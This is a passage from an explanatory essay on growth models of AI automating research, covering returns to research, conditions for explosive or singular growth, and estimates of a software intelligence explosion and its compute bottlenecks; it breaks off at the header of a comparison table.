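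Growth stays constant only if new researchers exactly make up for the rising difficulty. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = n × λ/β = n·r

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research, which is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of research effort sustains. In the long run, researchers cannot keep growing as a share of the population, so n is the population growth rate. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research drives growth but population growth limits it. If the population stops growing, technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

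### What changes when machines do the research

Suppose that machines replace all researchers while production still needs workers, so that output is proportional to A × L. (L now stands for the workforce.) The economy builds machines in proportion to its output, so research effort is also proportional to A × L, and the equation becomes

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

If r is below one, growth again settles at a constant rate:

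g_A = n·r/(1 − r)

The formula adds up rounds of feedback. Population growth of 1% raises technology by r%, which raises output and the number of machine researchers by another r%, which raises technology by r²%, and so on. The sum r + r² + r³ + … equals r/(1 − r) if r is below one and grows without limit otherwise. If r is above one, the exponent λ − β is positive and takes the place of φ in y' = a·y^(1+φ), so technology reaches infinity at a finite date.

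| Returns to research, r | Long-run growth with human researchers | With machine researchers | With machine researchers and a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33n | 0.5n | Slows towards zero |
| 3/5 | 0.6n | 1.5n | Slows towards zero |
| 0.9 | 0.9n | 9n | Slows towards zero |
| 1 | n | Double exponential | Exponential |
| 5 | 5n | Singular | Singular |

With a constant population and r below one, the growth rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time whether researchers are human or machine, so exponential growth is not sustained in either case. The rate stays higher with machine researchers by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 1.5 at r = 1/3 and 2.5 at r = 3/5.

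Growth also takes a long time to reach its long-run rates. Suppose that r = 3/5, λ = 1, the population grows 1% a year, and the machines initially provide only as much research effort as the people they replace. Growth in technology then rises from 0.6% towards 1.5% a year, but takes about 125 years to get halfway.

### Estimates of r from human research

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found falling research productivity in every case studied. Trammell and Korinek use this work to put r at about 1/3 for the whole economy. At that value, each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research effort to keep growth constant. Replacing all researchers with machines would raise long-run growth from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

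Part of the fall in research productivity may have a temporary cause. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the number of US researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the workforce rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able candidates were already researchers, this expansion brought in less able people. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than the average researcher.

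Ekerdt and Wu conclude that average ability fell by 49%, mainly because many more people went to college. Correcting for this fall makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, attributes half of the measured decline in research productivity to the fall in average ability.

Trammell and Korinek take the corrected r to be about 3/5, which is roughly 1.85 times 1/3. They use it for machine researchers because an AI developer can run many copies of its most capable model, so average ability need not fall as the number of researchers grows. Replacing researchers would then raise long-run growth from 0.6n to 1.5n.

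Ekerdt and Wu's own data would support a higher figure. Without the correction, the data imply an r of about 0.56 if λ is 1. Multiplying by 1.85 gives 1.03, which is above one, so the model reaches infinity in finite time. But such a small excess over one has little practical meaning, because with λ = 1, a constant population and technology initially growing at 1% a year, this would take about 3,400 years.

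Other values that Ekerdt and Wu list from the literature are much further apart. If λ is 1, they imply an r from 0.05 to more than 8. The highest value comes from a study of the expulsion of Germans from eastern Europe after the Second World War, which suddenly enlarged the population of some German regions.

The value of r also differs between industries. Bloom and colleagues calculate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so Trammell and Korinek put r at about 5 for semiconductors. Returns to research can therefore be far above one even in a field where ideas have become much harder to find.

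At r = 5, replacing researchers with machines could make chip performance reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose that performance doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 46% a year, and that machines running on those chips take over the research. With λ = 1, β is 0.2 and λ − β is 0.8, so performance would reach infinity after 1/(0.8 × 0.46) = 2.7 years. With λ = 0.5, it would take 5.4 years. These figures assume that chip research needs no other scarce input and that past progress did not depend on discoveries in other industries. Trammell and Korinek state the second assumption explicitly, and it probably makes the estimate of r too high.

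#### Would machines have the same returns?

All these estimates describe people. Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why machines might do better.

Adding human researchers means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a larger research budget could pay for one larger, well-connected machine, which would raise λ. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because a human mind can consider only small combinations of existing ideas. β would be lower for machines that could consider larger combinations.

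Aghion and colleagues make a similar distinction. If progress slows because each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier, a machine that can absorb far more knowledge than a person may avoid the problem. But machines face the same difficulty as human researchers if progress slows because the easy ideas have already been found.

The research equation also measures machines by the number of human researchers they replace, which works poorly for a machine that is more intelligent than any of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) directly models how AI capabilities affect research results and quantifies what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He proposes using AI benchmarks to identify the fields where progress could speed up.

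### Why growth can surge even if r is low

In the long-run formulas, the number of machine researchers grows only as fast as the economy. At first it could grow much faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide. The computing power of those chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and spending on information processing equipment is still less than 2% of US output, so it has plenty of room to grow.

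Suppose that research effort doubles every ten months for ten doublings and then stays constant. Technology grows by 1% a year at the start, r is 1/3, and λ is 1, so β is 3. Leaving aside any further feedback from higher output, growth in technology would follow this path:

| | Research effort | Growth of technology | Technology level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1% a year | 1 |
| After 8.3 years | 1,024 | 27% a year | 3.4 |
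| After 18.3 years | 1,024 | 3% a year | 7 |

Progress in this economy would look like an explosion for eight years, even though r is too low to sustain one. The surge ends because each further doubling of technology needs eight times as much effort, and effort has stopped growing.

The size of the surge also depends on λ and β separately. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, r is still 1/3, but growth peaks at 15% instead of 27%. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of the two exponents, so their evidence is much less informative about a surge than about the long run.

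A temporary surge could also have permanent effects if it leads to machines that can do all the work of production. The economy would then move to one of the faster growth paths that follow from replacing workers. Trammell and Korinek think automating research may raise growth permanently in this way.

### Automating research step by step

Machines already do many parts of research, such as statistical analysis and searching the literature. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing research into tasks, as they do with production. The results depend on how many of these tasks machines take over, and on whether they keep taking over more.

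- **A single step of automation.** If the tasks are gross complements and ideas get harder to find, technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate does not change. At an elasticity of 0.5, taking over half of all research tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. With r = 1/3, technology ends up about 1.6 times as high as it would have been.
- **A single step, with tasks combined through a Cobb-Douglas formula.** Long-run growth rises permanently. If machines do a share f of the tasks, it is n·r/(1 − r·f). At r = 1/3, automating half of research raises growth from 0.33n to 0.4n.
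- **Continuous automation.** If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year and tasks are complements, the effective number of researchers grows at n + θ/(1 − σ), where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Technology grows at r times that rate. This is a faster exponential.
- **Full automation.** Growth becomes singular if r is above one.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy uses a simple example to compare human research with the last two cases. Technology advances in steps. Each step lets people use ten times as much energy as before and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the previous step. The number of human inventors doubles every century, so each step takes a century.

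If robots do all the inventing and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. After a step of a hundred years, the next three take twenty years, four years and less than one year.

If machines instead take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks every year and every task is essential, each step takes about 23 years. The pace is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. Clancy concludes that the speed at which machines take over tasks matters, but the share they already do doesn't matter until it reaches 100%.

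This conclusion depends on a plentiful supply of machines. In Clancy's example, the number of robots rises tenfold whenever research becomes twice as hard, so r is 3.3. If r is below one, the supply of machines eventually fails to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. In that case, long-run growth cannot exceed n·r/(1 − r), the rate under full automation, however quickly machines take over tasks. If the population is also constant, growth fades towards zero. Continuous automation could still support steady growth for a long time before the shortage of machines slowed it.

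#### Why the singularity looks easy in some models

In Aghion and colleagues' example of full automation, a Type II explosion, which reaches infinity at a finite date, occurs if a research team of a given size adds more to technology in absolute terms when technology is more advanced. This condition looks mild, since the team's percentage contribution may still fall. In the research equation, it means that β is below one.

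The condition is simple because the example sets λ to 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries. In general, β must be below λ. If λ were 0.5, β would have to be below 0.5, so existing knowledge would have to help researchers considerably more.

Even with λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3. At that value, a team whose technology is twice as advanced adds only a quarter as much to it in absolute terms. The example is compatible with this pessimistic estimate because both follow from the same equation, with different values of β. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on average points to slowing innovation, and that growth does not explode if innovation slows enough.

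### When machines also take over production

So far, better technology has raised output only in proportion to A. If machines also do part of the work in production, extra output pays for machines that raise output further. Let a again be the exponent on capital in a Cobb-Douglas formula for output, and let machines do a share f of research, also through a Cobb-Douglas formula. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − a)%, and the extra machine researchers then raise technology by r·f/(1 − a)%. Growth is singular if this feedback is above 1%, which means

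a + r·f > 1

Trammell and Korinek derive this condition, which is written here in terms of r. The third example of Aghion and colleagues has the same condition if output is proportional to A, though their version also allows output to respond more or less strongly to technology. Trammell found an error in their original proof and corrected it without changing the condition. Jones's notes on the paper also link to an "elegant" proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

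Machines can therefore cause a singularity without doing everything. The next table gives the share of production tasks, a, that they must exceed.

| Returns to research, r | Machines do half of research | Machines do all research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 83% | 67% |
| 3/5 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | None needed | None needed |

Capital's present exponent of about a third is too low to meet the condition in the first two rows, though it falls only slightly short if r is 3/5 and machines do all research. If a + r·f equals one, growth is exponential with a constant population. If a + r·f is below one, sustained exponential growth requires a growing population.

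If machines do all the work of production and no fixed input limits it, a is 1 and any amount of automated research is enough. Land makes little difference, because if it receives 5% of income, a is 0.95 and machines need to do only 15% of research at r = 1/3. The pessimistic estimate of r, which matters a great deal if machines replace only researchers, therefore hardly matters if they also replace workers.

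These results rely on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which no task or resource is indispensable. If tasks are gross complements, even a few that only people can do prevent the singularity. Similarly, if natural resources are gross complements to machines, output can eventually grow only as fast as the technology for using resources improves. In that case, Trammell and Korinek find that growth slows in the long run if r is below one, even when machines do all production and research. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because resources currently receive a small share of income.

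### Several fields of research

A single r for the whole economy hides differences as large as that between 1/3 and 5. It also leaves out how progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Davidson and colleagues, in National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) Working Paper 35155, include this effect by modelling research as a network. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, for example, better chips run more AI researchers, who then design better chips and software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

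A case with two fields illustrates how feedback adds up across a network. Suppose that the number of machine researchers is proportional to the performance of chips multiplied by the efficiency of AI software, and leave the economic loop aside. If machines and people combine through a Cobb-Douglas formula in each field, growth is singular when

r_software × f_software + r_chips × f_chips > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.9 for software. Fully automating software research then leaves the total below the threshold of 1. If machines also do 5% of chip research, where r is 5, they add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.15. A field in which machines do very little of the work can therefore push the total above 1 if its returns are high.

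Davidson and colleagues find a similar pattern in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The six-year figure assumes that recent trends continue well beyond the range in which they have been observed, so it is much less certain than the claim that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

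The formula for a single field, n·r/(1 − r·f), suggests that faster exponential growth may occur only over a narrow range of automation. The growth rate doubles when r·f reaches a half, and there is no constant rate once r·f reaches one. An economy that had automated enough research to double its long-run growth rate would therefore be halfway to the point where growth becomes explosive.

This doubling would not necessarily give warning of the explosion, because actual growth can take decades to approach its long-run rate. The explosion may also be impossible. With a single field and r = 1/3, full automation raises r·f only to 1/3, so the growth rate rises by at most half.

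### Research that cannot speed up indefinitely

In the research equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, but some economists doubt this. Technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, although the number of researchers has grown enormously. The equation explains this by assuming that ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek describe an alternative, in which extra researchers eventually stop speeding up progress, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. If this capped technology's growth at 4% a year and it now grew at 2%, machines could at most double its growth rate.

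The ceiling might rise as technology improves, for example if better instruments shortened each experiment. Replacing researchers could then still lead to explosive growth, depending on how strongly technology affects the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek think economists can only speculate about this today.

The need for profits also limits growth. A company that invents a cheaper way to make a product earns extra money only until somebody invents an even cheaper way. If inventions arrived faster and faster, this period would shrink towards zero, and companies would have no reason to pay for them. Aghion and colleagues build a model in which each invention takes two steps, one done by machines and one by people. Speeding up the machines' step makes every invention obsolete sooner, which discourages companies from paying people to do the other step, so growth can slow down.

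Trammell and Korinek add that capital is already the only input to research in many models of this type, which still do not predict an explosion. But the argument is about private incentives, so it is weaker for government-funded research.

Physical limits could also hold back research by machines far more intelligent than people. In their fourth example, Aghion and colleagues let an AI system improve its own cognitive abilities until they become infinite in finite time. If production also requires physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. For output to become infinite too, the system must keep finding ways to make physical work more productive, and the laws of nature may prevent this. They note that since the Second World War, computers have become about 10^11 times faster, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits on their efficiency. Economic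 growth has not accelerated over that period.

Once machines do all the work of production and no fixed input limits them, output grows double exponentially even if research can only ever advance at a steady pace.

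## Replacing the researchers who improve AI

When machines replace researchers elsewhere in the economy, a discovery usually has to raise output, which then pays for more machines. AI research can add to its own labour directly. If a developer finds a way to run an AI researcher on half the computation, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns.

These are improvements in software, which in this literature covers everything that improves AI systems without more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model. Better chips also speed up research, but they typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A developer can use better software almost immediately.

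Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI systems of expert ability cost about as much to run as today's systems.

### The software feedback loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for running AI researchers. The number of machine researchers is then

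L = C × A

Ord puts this into the research equation, which gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × (C × A)^λ = A^(λ−β) × C^λ

If C stays constant and λ is greater than β (so r is above one), the growth rate rises with A, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if r is below one, growth slows.

The equation has the same form as the one for an economy whose machines do all research, but with computing power in place of the human workforce. It gives faster growth here for two reasons. Most central estimates of r for AI software are above one, compared with about 1/3 for the whole economy. Also, a workforce might grow by 1% a year, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

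Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", because the machine researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Developers could also use the machine researchers' discoveries to train more capable systems, and presumably would whenever that helped more, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

Chan and colleagues show that gains in capability lead to the same equation if they also assume that each doubling of training efficiency (halving the computation needed to train a system of a given ability) is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable. Capability could be worth more, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

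### Estimates of r for AI software

In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once machines do all AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends that work. Both rely heavily on the research behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which estimates the returns to research effort for several kinds of software. The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

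Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure to account for how fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would differ from past research.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
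| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software has moved closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their median estimate is therefore 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This implies a roughly 60% chance that software progress will accelerate after full automation, at least at first.

The median r is so close to one that a modest change in a single step can remove the acceleration. For example, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. If the factor is 1.7 and the other steps are unchanged, r is 1.0.

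Other estimates are similar but no more precise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report its central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three fields together span 0.4 to 3.2, and two of them include values below one.

Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, 0.39, is the value of φ that Li and colleagues use to illustrate growth that reaches infinity within 19 months. With this value, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start.

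But a λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas models normally assume a factor of two at most. The estimate may be too high because computing power grew together with the number of researchers, and its effect was attributed to them. Chan and colleagues warn that this kind of confounding would make r too high for a period in which computing power grows slowly or not at all. Even if r is right, λ affects the timing. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

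### How far and how fast software could advance

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI systems take over all research at an AI company. They suppose that 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system thinks 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour.

Davidson and Houlden expect a much smaller gain in speed, because the machine researchers would duplicate each other's work and have to share the same computing power for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model mostly suggest that software progress would become 10 to 28 times as fast. To be conservative, they use a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

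The simulation also includes a limit to how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and ten thousand trillion (10^16) times more efficient before reaching it. They base part of this estimate on a comparison with people. A person learns for 30 years on the equivalent of about 10^24 operations, while the first AI system able to do all AI research might need 10^28. The rest comes from guesses about how far training could surpass the human brain's efficiency with better data and learning algorithms. As software approaches the limit, r falls in a straight line to zero.

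They measure the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and assume that software has contributed half of that progress. They find a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years. Both figures assume that computing power does not grow.

With every parameter in their equations at its median, most of this speed comes from the jump at the takeover. Software doubles every three months before the takeover and every 11 days right after it. The feedback then shortens each doubling by only about 3% at first. The pace peaks less than three months later, at about a sixth above its level just after the takeover, and then falls because r has dropped below one. By the end of the year, software has doubled 26 times, equivalent to about three years of overall progress, and a doubling takes six weeks.

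In this median case, replacing the researchers makes progress eight times as fast, and the feedback that could keep it accelerating adds little before it runs out. Only simulations with a much higher r or a larger initial jump produce ten years of progress in one year. At r = 3.6, progress accelerates for 72% of the way to the limit, compared with about 17% at r = 1.2.

Training time could slow this down, because a large training run can take three months or more, much longer than the 11-day doubling time. In one variant of the simulation, developers spend part of each improvement on shortening the training runs, and the results hardly change. Developers can also keep improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either method can achieve, so the initial jump may be less certain than the survey answers suggest.

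### Measuring the loop link by link

These simulations begin when machines do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback already is while people and machines work together. They break the loop into three links and measure each as an elasticity.

- The first is the return to research, which is r under another name.
- The second elasticity measures how much more capable AI systems become as software gets more efficient.
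- The third measures how much research effort increases as AI systems become more capable.

The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three. If the product is above one, AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or data. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency, the number of staff at leading companies and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimated return is about 1.

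The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Data on past models suggest that each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points. If more efficient software has the same effect as more computation, doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so the elasticity is 4.5 divided by ln 2, or about 6.5.

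Almost no evidence exists on the third elasticity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The product of the three elasticities reaches one when the third is 1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and at this threshold those points double research effort. The equation L = C × A assumes this same relationship, that doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

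For comparison, they roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56.

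Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if engineers did become four times as productive, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research needs computing power as well as labour. It would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. The comparison is even rougher because the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

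The threshold is uncertain, however. One of the listed estimates is that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, which is less than 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

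#### Why the figure should rise

Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more research effort than the last. They think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the latest points may already add more than that.

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that fit this expectation. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that they did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the amount of work AI does, but Chan and colleagues think that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

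Another method in the same paper suggests that the threshold may be hard to reach. It treats one extra point of capability as equivalent to 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. The increase in total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. For each point to increase total effort by 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running them. The 15% to 30% range comes partly from a 2023 study, and newer systems may gain more from each point.

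### Growth spurts

Even if the product of the elasticities rises above one, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help with some parts of its own development much more than with others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose that two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation by 45%. Another tenfold improvement cuts what remains by only 8%, because the other process now accounts for almost all of it. Progress therefore accelerates at first, but the acceleration ends unless AI researchers also learn to improve the other process.

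A spurt can also end because the process has little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50% of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are cheap to check, as when an AI researcher looks for ways to make an existing model run faster. Testing a new model design costs more. The evaluation organisation METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for much longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This was a single task, and better agents might level off later.

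Software efficiency could also grow superexponentially for a while without a matching acceleration in economic growth. The feedback loop requires only that AI systems get better at improving AI. They might become superhuman at optimising algorithms while progressing slowly at work that is hard to check or that needs data from the physical world.

### Computing power for experiments

Machine researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of machine researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments. How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing power are gross substitutes or gross complements.

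*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for explosive growth in each case, assuming total computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ is above β, so r is above one |
| Exactly one | λ × labour's share of research effort is above β |
| Below one | β is below zero |

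In the last case, research effort has a limit that adding machine researchers can't raise, so growth could explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly one, and their r already includes labour's share.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought much more computing power per employee, as you would expect if computing power and labour are easy to substitute for each other. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

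The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest models, or at least grow in proportion to them. Computing power became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10 in this version. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more experiments could not make up for a lack of researchers, or more researchers for a lack of experiments.

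Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate is also hard to reconcile with the growth of companies' research teams. If extra researchers were useless without more large experiments, and the number of those experiments had not grown, companies would have had little reason to hire them.

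The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, and a value that low would make labour and computing power gross complements in this version as well.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. But some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the condition for an explosion. If machine researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, however, they would be able to run more and more useful experiments on the same chips, and computing power might not become a bottleneck.

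Companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or replacing human labour with AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

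The feedback loop could also stall if better algorithms help only when developers train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which estimates that algorithms for the initial training of language models have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

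Most estimates of software progress take the growth in AI capability and subtract the part that more computing power would have produced by itself. If algorithms and computing power work only in combination, the remainder includes gains that would stop once computing power stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training computation. With 100 units of computation, raising software quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further, even to a million, has no effect until the developer gets more chips.

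A less extreme version could still change the result of their calculation. If efficiency could grow only 1.5-fold a year on fixed hardware while research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 0.37 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 15% per point to over 40%.

Past progress may have depended on scale because developers were looking for algorithms that suited their growing supply of chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be possible on fixed hardware, but only if research changes direction. Davidson and Houlden allow for this dependence on scale by reducing r from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on image recognition, where efficiency at a fixed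 level of ability doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's estimate.

### If computing power keeps growing

Most of these calculations hold computing power fixed to isolate the software loop. If computing power instead grows at a constant rate g_C and r is below one, g_C takes the place of population growth in the earlier formula for machine researchers:

g_A = g_C × r/(1 − r)

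At r = 0.4, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, software progress would fade if the stock of chips stayed fixed. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency would settle into growing 2.2-fold a year. With human researchers whose number also grew 3.3-fold a year, efficiency would grow 1.6-fold a year. Replacing them with machines therefore leads to faster exponential growth, which lasts only as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

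In a loop with a strength of 0.56, the rounds of feedback add up to 1/(1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times the original gain. If people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows 2.3 times as fast as it would without help from AI.

| Estimate | Fixed computing power | Steadily growing computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, r = 0.4 | Growth fades | Faster exponential until software nears its limit |
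| Davidson and Houlden, r = 1.2 at the start | Brief acceleration, then slower growth towards a limit | Reaches the limit sooner |
| Ho and Whitfill, r = 1.2 to 1.9 | Superexponential growth while r stays above one | The same, but faster |
| Cunningham and colleagues, loop strength of 0.56 | Growth fades | Faster exponential |
| Whitfill and Wu, gross substitutes | Superexponential growth if r is above one | The same, or a faster exponential if r is below one |
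| Whitfill and Wu, gross complements | Growth fades | Exponential growth if the number of large experiments also grows |
| Gundlach and colleagues, in the extreme case above | Capability reaches a ceiling | Capability grows with computing power |

More computing power does not automatically mean more large experiments. If a company doubles both its chips and the size of its largest models, it can run no more experiments at its largest size than it could before.

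The supply of chips can also become part of the feedback, because more capable AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop, so the total could exceed one even if the software loop alone does not. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Most of the money that AI companies spend still comes from investors, and the companies could come to need more than the economy can supply. Computing power would then stop growing at its recent pace, and the exponentials that depend on it would slow down.

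## What each kind of growth predicts about a sudden transition

People who expect AI to change the economy suddenly can mean at least three things. They may expect the growth rate to jump from one value to another, which would be a break in the trend. They may expect very large effects soon after the first clear signs. Or they may expect output, or some measure of AI capability, to approach infinity at a finite date.

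A change can be sudden in one of these ways and not in the others. A shift to a faster exponential can be abrupt without growth ever reaching infinity in finite time, whereas a hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time even though its growth rate rises smoothly. The time left before the hyperbola reaches infinity is always 1/(φ × current growth rate), so no point on the curve marks the start of an explosion.

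The table compares seven paths. It shows how many years growth takes to rise from 10% a year, about three times today's rate, to 69%, at which output doubles every year. This measures the time between noticing faster growth and seeing large effects. The last column applies a test by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explained below.

| Path | Break in the trend? | Years from 10% to 69% growth | Infinite at a finite date? | Christiano's test |
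|---|---|---|---|---|
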